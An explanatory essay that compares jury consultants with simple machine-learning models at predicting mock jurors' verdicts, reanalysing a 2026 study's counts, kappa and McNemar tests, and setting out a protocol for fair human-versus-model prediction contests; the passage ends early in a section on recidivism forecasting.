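# Simple Models Against Expert Consultants in Predicting Human Judgments

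## What is being predicted, and by whom?

Some professionals are paid to predict how other people will judge. A jury consultant tells a trial lawyer which prospective jurors will probably side with the opponent, and a campaign adviser picks the message expected to persuade voters. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared many kinds of experts with simple statistical formulas that use the same information. In one of the latest comparisons, *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) found that two standard machine-learning models outperformed three jury consultants.

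Predicting a judgment means using facts available beforehand to say what a particular person will decide. Each fact is called a cue, such as a juror's answer to one question on a form. The person's actual decision is called the label.

Labels of this kind vary for reasons that no questionnaire captures. Two people can give identical answers about employers and then disagree about a sacked worker's lawsuit. The same cue can also predict opposite judgments. *Scientific Jury Selection*, Cleary's review of the field, describes how jurors often go easy on a defendant who resembles them, yet sometimes hold that defendant to a higher standard and punish harder. Some people deliberately hide their views. Renato Stabile of Dubin Research & Consulting calls them "stealth jurors" in an interview with the legal journalist David Lat (*Why Jury Consultants Are Now Essential In High-Stakes Trials*, 2024).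 And a real verdict comes from a group that has heard the evidence, the lawyers and one another, so a consultant who has only the jurors' questionnaires can at best predict which way they lean.

### How lawyers remove jurors

To fill a jury, American court officials list eligible citizens and summon a sample of them. The judge, the lawyers or both then question those who turn up. This questioning is called voir dire, which San Juan County's *Jury Selection*, a guide for jurors in Washington State, translates as "to speak the truth". Practice differs a lot between courts. Under the federal civil rule, reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 47*, the judge may do the questioning, but must then let the lawyers ask any further questions the judge thinks proper, or ask those questions for them.

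Lawyers can remove a juror in two ways. A strike for cause needs a reason, such as a connection to one of the parties or a mind already made up, and the judge decides whether the reason is good enough. Lawyers may attempt any number of these. A peremptory strike needs no reason, but each side has only a few. The United States Code's *§1870. Challenges* (2023) gives each party in a federal civil case three, though the judge may allow more. Two Supreme Court decisions, *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) and *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994), bar lawyers from using peremptory strikes to remove people for their race or sex.

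Each side can only remove prospective jurors, not pick them, which is why Stabile told Lat that "jury deselection" would be a better name. Much of a consultant's advice at this point is about which people in the room are bad enough for the client to justify using one of its few strikes.

### From political trials to an industry

Social scientists came into this process as volunteers. In 1971 the US government was prosecuting Philip Berrigan and six other antiwar activists, the "Harrisburg Seven", on charges that included a conspiracy to kidnap Henry Kissinger. As Cleary tells it, Jay Schulman, a sociologist from Columbia University, suspected that the prosecutors had chosen Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, for its conservatism. Polling suggested that eight in ten registered voters there held views unfavourable to the defence. Schulman and several colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 residents, interviewed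 some of them again, and built a demographic profile of the people most and least likely to sympathise with the defendants. The defence used the profile to decide which jurors to strike. The jury hung on most of the charges and convicted only for smuggling letters out of prison. The method, which uses surveys, questionnaires and other social-science tools to advise on which jurors to remove, became known as scientific jury selection.

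A much fuller account of such a team at work comes from McConahay, Mullin and Frederick, in *The Uses of Social Science in Trials with Political and Racial Overtones*. They helped to defend Joan Little, a 20-year-old Black prisoner in North Carolina whom the state tried in 1975 for murdering a white jailer. Jury selection took ten working days and went through more than 200 people. For each one the defence combined six sources of advice:

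- a mathematical model, built from a random survey of the county at a cost of about $35,000, which estimated how willing a person would be to vote not guilty before hearing any evidence
- courtroom ratings of authoritarianism, a personality trait marked by rigidity and deference to authority, on a scale from 0 to 30
- ratings of body language from 1 to 5
- the lawyers' own experience
- a psychic
- Little's own feeling about the person

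The jury acquitted her in 78 minutes.

It is hard to say how much the method contributed to that. The six sources agreed on about 90 per cent of the jurors, but this is closer to reliability (agreement between raters) than to validity (agreement with the true outcome). The team expected the survey model to be 85 to 95 per cent accurate. Nobody could check this at the trial, because the people the defence struck never gave a verdict. McConahay and colleagues thought the most important thing they did was win a change of venue, which moved the trial to a less hostile county before jury selection began.

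Paying clients followed. In 1980 the telephone company MCI used scientific jury selection in its antitrust suit against AT&T, and the jury awarded it $600 million. Two years later 24 consultants met in Phoenix and founded what became the American Society of Trial Consultants, which now has more than 300 members, with backgrounds that include psychology, law and theatre. The trade is larger than the society's membership. Cleary cites a 1999 estimate of more than 400 firms, over 700 practitioners and $400 million in business. Demand seems to have grown since then. *Jury consulting booms in the Carolinas* (Cox, 2026) reports that some lawyers there would not go to trial without a consultant.

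What do these people do all day? The American Society of Trial Consultants (2025) describes the work in its professional code. Before the trial a consultant may run surveys or mock trials, draft questions for voir dire and write profiles of good and bad jurors for the client. In court the consultant watches the prospective jurors, takes notes, may give each one a rating, and recommends strikes. Mock trials have become a large part of the business. In a typical one, 50 to 100 paid local people hear a short version of the case and then deliberate in panels. Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements*, describes injury law firms that now hire online mock juries of up to 1,200 people. Rabb also reports the story of a defence lawyer whose opponents had each juror's social media posts, property records and employment on their laptops within an hour of seeing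 the list. (Rabb writes for an insurance trade paper and relies mostly on people who face these firms in court.)

Lat puts prices at tens of thousands of dollars for a few days' work and millions for a firm that works on a big case from the start through a months-long trial.

The American Society of Trial Consultants tells newcomers that trial consulting has no specific education or certification requirement, and Cleary notes that anyone can advertise as a trial consultant. The society's code forbids members to publish a win-loss record. This rule is sensible, since such a record would reflect the strength of the clients' evidence as well as the consultant's skill, but it leaves clients with few numbers for judging a consultant.

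### Scoring predictions on ten jurors

Suppose ten mock jurors rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agree that companies usually treat their workers fairly. They then read about a sacked worker's lawsuit, and each gives a verdict. All the data here are invented.

| Juror | Used for | Cue: "companies are fair" (1–5) | Label: verdict | Simple rule predicts | Consultant predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
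| A | training | 1 | plaintiff | | |
| B | training | 2 | plaintiff | | |
| C | training | 3 | plaintiff | | |
| D | training | 4 | defence | | |
| E | test | 1 | plaintiff | plaintiff | plaintiff |
| F | test | 2 | plaintiff | plaintiff | defence |
| G | test | 3 | plaintiff | plaintiff | plaintiff |
| H | test | 4 | plaintiff | defence | plaintiff |
| I | test | 4 | defence | defence | plaintiff |
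| J | test | 5 | defence | defence | defence |

Jurors A to D are the training cases. It is easy to find a rule that fits them perfectly: predict a plaintiff verdict from anyone who answers 3 or lower, and a defence verdict from anyone who answers 4 or 5. Getting all four right proves little, because the rule was built from their answers and verdicts. The fair score comes from the held-out test on jurors E to J, who were not used to build the rule.

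Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right. The rule gets five of the six test jurors right, or 83 per cent, and the consultant gets four, or 67 per cent. How good 67 per cent is depends on the mix of verdicts. Four of the six jurors found for the plaintiff, so the majority-class rule, which always predicts the more common outcome, also scores 67 per cent without using the questionnaire.

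Precision and recall measure different kinds of mistake. With "plaintiff" as the outcome of interest, precision is the share of jurors marked as plaintiff who really were, which is three out of three for the simple rule and three out of four for the consultant. Recall is the share of real plaintiff jurors that the predictor found. Both found three out of four, since the rule missed H and the consultant missed F. It makes sense to read the two numbers together, because anyone can reach a recall of 100 per cent by calling everybody a plaintiff juror.

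Kappa corrects accuracy for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the accuracy and $p_e$ is the accuracy expected if the predictor made the same number of "plaintiff" and "defence" calls at random. The simple rule makes three calls of each kind, and the true shares are 4/6 plaintiff and 2/6 defence, so $p_e$ is (3/6 × 4/6) + (3/6 × 2/6) = 0.50, and kappa is (0.83 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.67. The consultant makes four plaintiff calls and two defence calls, which raises $p_e$ to 0.56 and gives a kappa of 0.25. The majority-class rule has a kappa of exactly 0.

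Juror H and Juror I gave the same answer but reached opposite verdicts, so no rule that uses only this cue can predict both correctly.

### Four ways to turn cues into a prediction

Real questionnaires have many cues, and there are several standard ways to combine them.

A regression multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. A computer finds the weights that best fit the training labels. For an outcome with two possible values, such as a verdict, the usual version is logistic regression, which converts the sum into a probability.

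A points score is simple enough to work out in your head. It might give a juror one point for distrusting corporations, one for having lost a job unfairly and one for having sued somebody, and predict a plaintiff verdict from anyone with two or more points. Someone can choose the points by judgment or by rounding the coefficients from a regression.

For each new juror, a nearest-neighbour classifier finds a fixed number of the most similar training jurors and predicts the verdict that most of them gave. It has no weights. In the table above, juror H's single nearest neighbour is D, who also answered 4, so the prediction is defence. With three neighbours (D, C and B), it becomes plaintiff. Because the number of neighbours can change the prediction, the person building the model should choose it using only the training cases.

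Murthy and colleagues tested two models, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts jurors by a series of questions, such as whether they answered above 3 on fairness or have ever managed staff, until most people in each branch made the same decision. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training cases, so the forest grows each tree from a random resample of those cases, considers only a random subset of the cues at each split, and takes the majority prediction across trees.

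Joan Little's defence team had already combined two of these ideas in 1975. A program called Automatic Interaction Detection split the survey sample into groups with similar opinions, much as a decision tree does. The team then fitted a separate regression inside each group, so that income might predict opinions among young, college-educated Democrats, and preferred magazines might predict them among older Democrats who had stopped at high school.

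### Three questions to keep apart

When people ask whether jury consultants are any good, they may mean three different things, and the answers can differ.

The invented consultant does slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.25, where chance would give zero, and four out of six predictions right, where coin flips would average three. But coin flips would get four or more right about a third of the time, so this test is too small to show that the consultant can beat chance.

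A client should compare an expert's accuracy with that of a simple rule, which the client could use for free. The hypothetical consultant is only as accurate as always predicting "plaintiff" and less accurate than a cut-off on a single question. An expert can know enough about people to beat chance reliably and still not beat a simple rule.

A high score wouldn't show that an expert's method is scientific, because that depends on how the predictions are made and whether anyone else could repeat and check them. A consultant might be right most of the time without being able to explain why, and a team might run a careful survey, publish every step and find that nothing in it predicts verdicts. Robert Hirschhorn, who has picked juries for 40 years, told Lat that of his own approach "maybe 20 or 30 percent of it is science" and the rest is instinct. As an example, he described an asbestos case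 in which he worked for the plaintiff and, against the usual advice, kept an insurance company employee on the jury because she wore an unconventional crystal necklace. The case settled before a verdict, and she told the lawyers afterwards that the $15 million they had planned to ask for was not enough. This example covers only one juror, and measuring how often his instinct is right would take a written prediction and a label for every juror he has judged.

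## Can simple models beat jury consultants?

Murthy and colleagues compared simple models with three professional consultants at predicting the judgments of 137 mock jurors, and the models clearly won. The consultants' majority vote was correct for 95 jurors, a nearest-neighbour classifier for 109, and a random forest for 112. The consultants did much better than a naive rule, and the random forest beat the consultants by the same margin. But these results come from a single lawsuit, and the paper has unresolved issues that affect how far its findings can be relied on.

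### How the contest worked

The authors recruited 410 paid mock jurors through an online platform. Each juror filled in a questionnaire about attitudes to work, employers and lawsuits, plus background facts such as race and gender. All the jurors then gave a verdict in the same wrongful-termination case. Each questionnaire yielded 29 features, which are cues in the numerical form that a model needs.

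Murthy and colleagues trained the models on the answers and verdicts of 273 jurors and tested them on another 137. Three consultants received the test jurors' answers without the verdicts and classified each person as a plaintiff juror or a defence juror. The researchers scored the consultants' majority call. The models and the consultants therefore had the same information about each test juror, but only the models had 273 examples with known verdicts from the same case.

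Murthy and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to choose settings, such as the number of neighbours, without using the test jurors. They divided the 273 training jurors into five groups, built each candidate model on four groups and scored it on the fifth, and rotated until every group had been used for scoring. They then rebuilt the best version of each model on all 273 jurors and ran it once on the test set. This is standard good practice, and it means the models were tested on jurors who weren't used to build or tune them.

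Both models were also retrained on training sets of different sizes. Their accuracy on the left-out groups kept rising as the training set grew, so more labelled jurors would probably have improved them further. At every size, both models got nearly all of their own training jurors right, but this means very little. A nearest-neighbour classifier can do this simply because each training juror is his or her own nearest neighbour.

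### Who got how many right

Murthy and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall for each predictor, but not the majority-class rule or kappa. They plot the breakdown of right and wrong predictions only as proportions, but the published figures are precise enough to recover the counts.

The consultants' accuracy of 0.693 on 137 jurors means they classified 95 correctly. Their recall of 0.756 and precision of 0.720 fit a test set with 78 jurors in the class of interest, if the consultants placed 82 jurors in that class and were right about 59. No class size other than 78 fits the recall figures of all three predictors. The class is almost certainly the plaintiff jurors, because the authors describe the nearest-neighbour classifier, which has the highest recall, as particularly strong on plaintiff jurors.

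| Predictor | "Plaintiff" calls: right / wrong | "Defence" calls: right / wrong | Total right | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-class rule | 78 / 59 | 0 / 0 | 78 | 0.569 | 0 |
| Consultants' majority vote | 59 / 23 | 36 / 19 | 95 | 0.693 | 0.37 |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | 69 / 19 | 40 / 9 | 109 | 0.796 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | 67 / 14 | 45 / 11 | 112 | 0.818 | 0.63 |

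The agreement expected by chance for the consultants is (82/137 × 78/137) + (55/137 × 59/137), or about 0.514, so their kappa is (0.693 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514), or 0.37. The same calculation gives 0.63 for the forest.

Calling every juror a plaintiff juror would have produced 59 mistakes. The consultants made 42 and the forest made 25, so the forest improved on this naive rule by twice as much as the consultants did (34 fewer mistakes against 17). The consultants' accuracy of 69 per cent is still a real improvement on the rule's 57 per cent, even if it sounds poor for paid professionals.

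The consultants also got the overall balance about right, predicting 82 plaintiff jurors when there were 78, so they didn't systematically overestimate either side's support. Their mistakes came from assigning individual jurors to the wrong side.

Suppose a plaintiff's lawyer in a federal civil case uses all three peremptory strikes on people chosen at random from those predicted to be defence jurors. The consultants were wrong on 19 of the 55 people they called defence jurors, so a lawyer relying on them would waste, on average, about one strike on a friendly juror. The forest was wrong on 11 of 56, so the average waste would be about 0.6 of a strike.

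Real lawyers strike the jurors who worry them most, not jurors at random, and a consultant might be much better at spotting the worst three jurors than at sorting all 137. The study didn't test this, because it scored only two-way predictions. It also didn't cover the advice consultants give on things other than which way a juror leans. Richard Gabriel, who runs a trial consulting company in Los Angeles, says in ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors* (2023) that he sometimes looks for the most talkative or sociable person in the room, and that a job title reveals little about who will lead the others.

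### Could the gap be luck?

With 137 jurors, a lead of 14 or 17 could in principle come from an unusually favorable sample. Murthy and colleagues checked this in two ways.

The researchers first used a bootstrap, which treats the test set as a stand-in for the wider population. A computer draws 137 jurors from the test set at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the gap between model and consultants, repeating this 5,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results are the confidence interval. For the forest, the gap was 12.3 percentage points, with an interval from 5.8 to 19.7, or roughly 8 to 27 jurors out of 137. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, it was 10.1 points, with an interval from 2.2 to 19.0, or roughly 3 to 26 jurors. Both intervals exclude zero, but they are wide, so the data are about as consistent with a modest advantage for the models as with a very large one.

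The other check was McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for comparing two yes-or-no results on the same people. It works like this for the forest:

1. For each test juror, note whether the consultants were right and whether the forest was right.
2. Set aside the 91 jurors on whom both were right and the 21 on whom both were wrong. These jurors can't help to decide which predictor is better.
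3. Count the jurors who remain, which statisticians call the discordant pairs. There are 25. The forest alone was right on 21 of them and the consultants alone on 4.
4. Ask how likely such a lopsided split would be if the two were equally good. In that case each of the 25 jurors would be a coin flip, and 25 flips would split 21 to 4 or worse less than once in a thousand tries.

There is a shortcut for the last step. With $b$ and $c$ as the two counts of discordant pairs, compute

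$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and look the result up in a standard table, where anything above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a split at least this lopsided if the two predictors were equally good.) For the forest this is 17² / 25, or 11.56, and the p-value is about 0.0007. Murthy and colleagues report 0.001.

The nearest-neighbour classifier was right and the consultants wrong on 24 jurors, and the reverse was true on 10. McNemar's formula gives 14² / 34, or 5.76, and a p-value of about 0.016. The published p-value is 0.026, which matches a 1948 variant of the test that subtracts one from the difference before squaring it, giving 13² / 34. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test across 9,595 scenarios and advised against ever reporting this one because it is too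 cautious. When set to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, it averaged 1.9 per cent. They prefer the mid-p test, which gives about 0.017 here, so the evidence for the nearest-neighbour classifier is slightly stronger than the published p-value suggests.

The paper says only that the consultants do better than chance, but the same test can compare them with the majority-class rule. The consultants correctly identified 36 defence jurors whom the rule got wrong, and missed 19 plaintiff jurors whom the rule got right. That gives a test statistic of 17² / 55, or 5.25, and a p-value of about 0.02. The consultants' skill is probably real, though the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the forest beat them. The winner leads by 17 jurors in both comparisons, but the consultants disagreed with the rule about more jurors than they did with the forest, so a lead of that size could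 more easily arise by chance.

There is no good reason to prefer the forest to the nearest-neighbour classifier, since only three jurors separate them.

All these figures measure only the uncertainty due to which jurors ended up in the test set. A different lawsuit or three different consultants could change the result by more than the intervals indicate.

### How much did the consultants know that the models missed?

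Combining the consultants' predictions with a model's can help only where the consultants are right and the model is wrong, which was rare for the forest. The consultants were also wrong about 21 of the 25 jurors the forest got wrong, so even knowing exactly when to trust them over the forest would raise its score only from 112 to 116 out of 137. They were right on 10 of the nearest-neighbour classifier's 28 mistakes, so the same knowledge would raise its score from 109 to 119. Nobody has that knowledge in practice, so the real gain from combining them would be smaller.

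The forest and the consultants both mispredicted the same 21 jurors, so some people's verdicts probably can't be predicted from this questionnaire by anyone.

The consultants agreed with one another (kappa 0.76) much more than they agreed with the jurors' true verdicts (0.37). Murthy and colleagues call the agreement among consultants moderate, which matches a scale that Mary McHugh proposed for medical settings. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* summarises that scale, on which 0.60 to 0.79 is moderate and 0.21 to 0.39 is minimal. The forest's agreement with the true verdicts (0.63) would therefore also be moderate, and the consultants' would be minimal. The labels are fairly arbitrary, and McHugh had clinical raters in mind. Still, the gap between the consultants' two scores illustrates reliability without much validity, since they seem to have shared a picture of a plaintiff juror that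 was only partly right.

The paper gives no scores for the individual consultants, so readers can't tell whether one of the three was excellent but outvoted by the other two. But if the kappa of 0.76 holds for the test jurors, any two consultants made the same call on about 88 per cent of them, and the three split two against one on only about 24 jurors. The consultants' average score would then be within about eight of the majority vote's 95, ranging from 87 if every lone dissent was wrong to 103 if every one was right.

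A single consultant could still have matched the forest's 112, but only as the lone dissenter on at least 17 of those 24 jurors, and right nearly every time. That seems unlikely. (This is a rough calculation from one rounded number. The authors could replace it with three accuracies.)

### Which questions carried the signal

A random forest doesn't have weights to inspect as a regression does, so Murthy and colleagues used Gini importance to measure how much the forest relied on each item. Each time a tree splits jurors on an item, the verdicts within the two resulting groups should be less mixed than in the original group. An item's Gini importance is its share of the total reduction in mixing across all the trees. It doesn't show the direction of the relationship between the item and the verdict.

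| Item, in paraphrase | Share of importance |
|---|---|
| Diversity programmes give some groups an unfair advantage | 15.5% |
| Employers should weigh race, among other factors, in hiring and promotion | 13.6% |
| People who claim not to see colour are showing racial bias | 12.5% |
| Which side would find it harder to convince you in a job discrimination case | 11.9% |
| People who sue companies mostly want money | 10.1% |
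| Success at work comes mostly from merit | 8.3% |
| Losing a job is no great matter for a hard worker | 4.8% |

Every other item has less than 4 per cent.

The top three items are all about race and diversity, and together they account for 42 per cent of the total, while the item on whether too many corporations behave unethically to make money accounts for 2.6 per cent. This is a little surprising for a lawsuit about being sacked, but it makes sense if the jurors understood the dismissal as possible discrimination. The forest would then have learned what divides people over this particular case, and the same items might be of little use in a suit about a faulty ladder.

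Importance shares can understate how useful an opinion is for prediction when more than one item measures it. For example, one item is about human resources departments existing to help staff, and another is about them existing to protect the company. Either could largely replace the other, so the forest splits the importance between them (3.9 and 3.7 per cent).

To test how far the result depended on a few items, the authors retrained both models on random subsets of the attitude items, 50 times for each subset size. The forest's average accuracy was 80.2 per cent with 90 per cent of the items, 76.8 with 70 per cent of them, and 71.4 with half of them (eight items). The nearest-neighbour classifier declined similarly, averaging 72.3 per cent with eight items.

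The decline is gradual, as Murthy and colleagues stress, but it is also fairly large. The full forest classified 34 more jurors correctly than the majority-class rule, and the forest with half the items classified 20 more, so removing half the items eliminated around 40 per cent of the advantage. I find it more telling about the consultants that a forest using eight randomly chosen attitude items did about as well on average as they did with the whole questionnaire, though a fair number of the 50 random selections probably scored below the consultants' 69.3 per cent.

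The authors also asked whether facts such as race and gender would help. They left these out of their main models and then put them back as a check. Accuracy didn't move at all: 81.8 per cent for the forest either way, and 79.6 per cent for the nearest-neighbour classifier. They conclude that what jurors think predicts their verdicts and that who they are adds nothing useful on top. That fits what Gabriel told ABA Journal about his own practice, which is that he looks for life experience, attitudes and beliefs. It would be convenient for lawyers as well, who may not strike jurors for their race or sex. (The attitude items may still track race to some degree, which this check doesn't address.)

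### Loose ends in the paper

Unclear reporting makes the check on race and gender hard to interpret. The item about employers weighing race in hiring asks for an opinion, but the paper's list of important items classes it as demographic and every other item as attitudinal. It is the second most important item in the forest. If the attitude-only models left it out because of its label, the forest lost its second-best cue and still got exactly 112 jurors right. If they kept it, the comparison between "attitudinal" and "demographic" cues doesn't quite match its labels.

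The fourteen items on that list add up to 99 per cent of the total importance, which leaves under 1 per cent for everything else. Trees usually make a few splits on useless cues, so a dozen or more background facts would normally account for more than that. The list therefore probably comes from a forest that was not given race or gender. If so, the low importance reported for demographic cues may be largely that of one mislabelled opinion.

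It is also odd that adding new cues left the accuracy of both models unchanged to three decimal places. Extra columns change which jurors count as nearest neighbours and which items each tree can try, so a few predictions normally flip. The flips might have cancelled out exactly in both models. The details are supposed to be in an "Appendix X", but the paper's appendices are lettered A to C, so this looks like an unfilled placeholder.

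Participants could answer "neither" instead of choosing a side, and Murthy and colleagues say that they excluded those who did. But the 273 training jurors and 137 test jurors add up to 410, the full number of participants. Perhaps 410 is the count after the exclusions, and the paper omits how many people originally took part. Or perhaps nobody chose "neither", or those jurors stayed in under some other label. This matters because people who can't choose a side are presumably the hardest to predict. A real jury pool contains them, so if the study dropped many of them, the reported accuracies are all higher than they would be in court.

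One item was a question about which side would have a harder time convincing the juror in an employment discrimination case, which comes close to asking for the verdict in advance. The consultants could see the answer too, so the models had no extra information, and lawyers do try to ask this kind of question in voir dire. But part of the forest's success may come from taking jurors at their word more consistently than the consultants did, which is less impressive than inferring a hidden leaning from scattered opinions. Rerunning everything without that item would show how much it matters. The random selections of items don't show this, because they remove it only some of the time and always together with others.

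For the question of whether simple models can beat consultants, the largest omission is that Murthy and colleagues didn't try any very simple ones. A random forest is a standard tool, but it combines a large number of trees. The paper tests neither logistic regression nor a unit-weight score, which would code each attitude item so that higher means friendlier to the plaintiff, put all the items on the same scale and add them up. The score wouldn't need the training verdicts, provided someone could guess each item's direction, so it would have been a fairer match for consultants who had no verdicts to learn from. If this sum also got around 110 jurors right, adding up the answers would have been enough to beat the consultants. If it got 95, the forest's advantage would come from something subtler, such as combinations of answers that matter only together.

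I'd guess that a sum or a regression would perform much closer to the forest than to the consultants, since most of the important items seem to be agree-or-disagree opinions whose effects run in one direction. The study doesn't test this, and a regression on all 29 features could also do poorly with only 273 training jurors.

Murthy and colleagues promise to release their code and data when the paper is published. With the 410 questionnaires and verdicts, anyone could run the missing regression, compute the plain sum, remove the item that is nearly a question about the verdict, and count the jurors who answered "neither".

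## What makes the comparison fair?

The consultants who lost to the random forest could reasonably object that the models had learned from 273 verdicts in the same lawsuit, while the consultants had seen none. Whether this was unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison, and it is the hardest issue in the design.

### A protocol for the contest

Suppose a research team wants to test jury consultants, or any other experts on how people will judge, against a simple model. A sound design would go roughly like this:

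1. Fix the target. A juror's private verdict after reading a summary and the same juror's vote after deliberating are different outcomes, and a predictor can be good at one and poor at the other. The team should also check its labels. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested whether a language model can pick the winner when a company tries two versions of a web page on real visitors. Of 336 winners recorded in a commercial library of such trials, 148 came from trials without a statistically significant result, so many of the "right answers" may have been luck.
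2. Ask for a prediction, not a decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that a judge who jails a defendant may be punishing one crime and not forecasting another, and that nobody learns what the jailed person would have done if free. Consultants raise the same problem. They may recommend a strike for reasons other than the likely verdict, and a struck juror never gives one.
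3. Give both sides the same cues about each case.
4. Draw the test cases at random from the kind of cases the experts normally face. A researcher who hand-picks surprising cases can make any expert look bad. If the sample has an unusual mix of outcomes, tell the experts the mix, because the model will learn it from its training labels.
5. Blind the experts to the outcomes and to one another's answers, as Murthy and colleagues did. Leave out anyone who may already know the answers, which for Dooskin meant web-testing professionals who had studied the library's published cases.
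6. Give the experts a real chance and report the conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems, asks evaluators to state how much time people had and what resources they could use, since poor conditions can understate human ability. Few researchers do this. The audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on tests of image-reading AI. Of these, 49 include a human baseline, and only one states a time limit.
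7. Include trivial baselines, such as the majority-class rule and a cut-off on a single cue. In Dooskin's library, always picking the new version of the page is right 76 per cent of the time, because companies test changes they expect to win and curators like to show off successes.
8. Lock the analysis before anyone makes a prediction, including the main measure, the number of cases and what would count as a win. Dooskin's team had a setting at which their language model reached a kappa of about 0.35 on the data they had used to develop it. They committed in advance to a single test of that setting on other data, and the kappa came out at −0.10. (That test was too small to settle the matter, and the team reported it as inconclusive. Dooskin's company sells these predictions, so its willingness to publish the result counts in its favour.)
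9. Score both sides on the same held-out cases, and compare them with a paired test such as McNemar's.
10. Report kappa and calibration beside accuracy, and give each expert's own score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) criticises machine-learning researchers for measuring human accuracy rather casually. On part of one well-known image-labelling test, the best human labeller made less than 1 per cent errors and clearly beat the best models of 2020, which an average over human labellers could have hidden.

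### What accuracy leaves out

A model with no skill can still have respectable accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other. In Dooskin's locked test, the language model got 25 of its 33 confident predictions right (76 per cent), but the new version of the page had won 31 of those 33 trials. The model was wrong all six times it picked the old version, and it missed both trials the old version won. Its kappa was −0.10, slightly worse than chance.

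Calibration applies to predictions that come as probabilities. If a consultant tells a lawyer that each of 100 jurors has a 70 per cent chance of favouring the plaintiff, and the consultant is well calibrated, about 70 of them will. The usual summary measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

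A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the juror finds for the plaintiff and 0.49 if not, and always answering 50 per cent scores exactly 0.25. The score depends on good sorting as well as good calibration, so it makes sense to look at a calibration table too.

Murthy and colleagues collected only binary predictions, so we can't check how well calibrated the consultants were. Collecting probabilities isn't hard. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) had online participants choose among 30 probabilities for each case and paid a bonus based on the Brier score, which gives people a reason to state what they really believe.

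### Same cues, different preparation

Giving both sides the same cues can both hurt and help the consultants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a judge sees the recorded facts available to an algorithm, but also relevant details that nobody recorded, such as signs of remorse, and distractions, such as irrelevant demeanour. In a contest based only on questionnaires, the consultants lose what they would have learned from watching jurors answer, but they also avoid a lot of material that might have misled them. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

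A team that wants to keep the courtroom information can use a test from *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024). The team finds groups of cases that no model of the chosen type can tell apart, then checks whether the expert's predictions still track the outcome within each group. Suppose 100 jurors look the same to every model based on the questionnaire, and half of them find for the plaintiff. The best a model can do is give each juror a 50 per cent chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. If a consultant who has watched the jurors gets 70 right, with the mistakes split evenly between the two verdicts, treating the consultant's calls as 70 per cent forecasts lowers the score to 0.21. The consultant then adds information that the model lacks, even if the model is better overall. In diagnosing collapsed lungs from X-rays, Alur and colleagues found that human judgment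 could improve the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30 per cent of patients.

The bigger asymmetry in the jury study is what each side had learned beforehand. The consultants had read the lawsuit materials, which the models never received, but had no verdicts from the case.

One argument that the comparison is unfair is that the models had verdicts from this suit and the consultants did not. The forest relied most on three questions about race and diversity. Someone who reads a summary of a wrongful-termination suit may well expect attitudes to employers to matter more, and only the verdicts can correct that expectation. Even a consultant with 30 years of practice had to guess what would divide people over the suit. On this view, the study measured the value of having 273 verdicts, and the consultants' skill had little to do with the outcome.

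Consultants are free to collect verdicts too. Scientific jury selection began with surveys of local residents, and some law firms now hire large online mock juries. If a mock juror costs $15, then 273 of them cost about $4,100, far less than the tens of thousands of dollars a consultant may charge for a few days' work. A consultant who relies on experience when verdicts are this cheap has chosen the weaker method, and a client can fairly hold that against the consultant.

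The reply seems right if the client is deciding what to buy. It does much less to show that the consultants' experience is worthless, and it doesn't cover a small case in which nobody has the time or money for a mock jury. Separating the two issues takes a design with four cells, of which the jury study filled two:

| | No verdicts from this lawsuit | 273 verdicts from this lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
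| Consultants | 95 of 137 right | not tested |
| Simple model | not tested | 112 of 137 right (random forest) |

Researchers would fill the top right cell by giving the consultants labelled examples. The 273 questionnaires contain nearly 8,000 values, more than anyone can absorb by reading, so a fairer version might add a one-page table showing how jurors who gave each answer voted. Another version would have the consultants practise on training jurors, learning the true verdict after each guess, and then predict new jurors' verdicts without feedback. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (2019) notes that, for people and machines alike, the difficulty of learning a rule may depend strongly on the sequence of examples. Giving each consultant the practice jurors in a different random order would deal with this.

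The bottom left cell requires a model built without any verdicts from the lawsuit in question. Researchers could train it on jurors from other employment suits, or use unit weights and guess the directions in advance. This model would be the natural comparison for a consultant who relies on experience from earlier trials. Murthy and colleagues had only one lawsuit, so they couldn't have trained a model on others.

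### What feedback did for amateur forecasters

Nobody seems to have run the full four-cell design on jury consultants, but a dispute in criminal justice gives some idea of how much labels and feedback help people. US courts use statistical tools to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. One of them, COMPAS, had been used to assess more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

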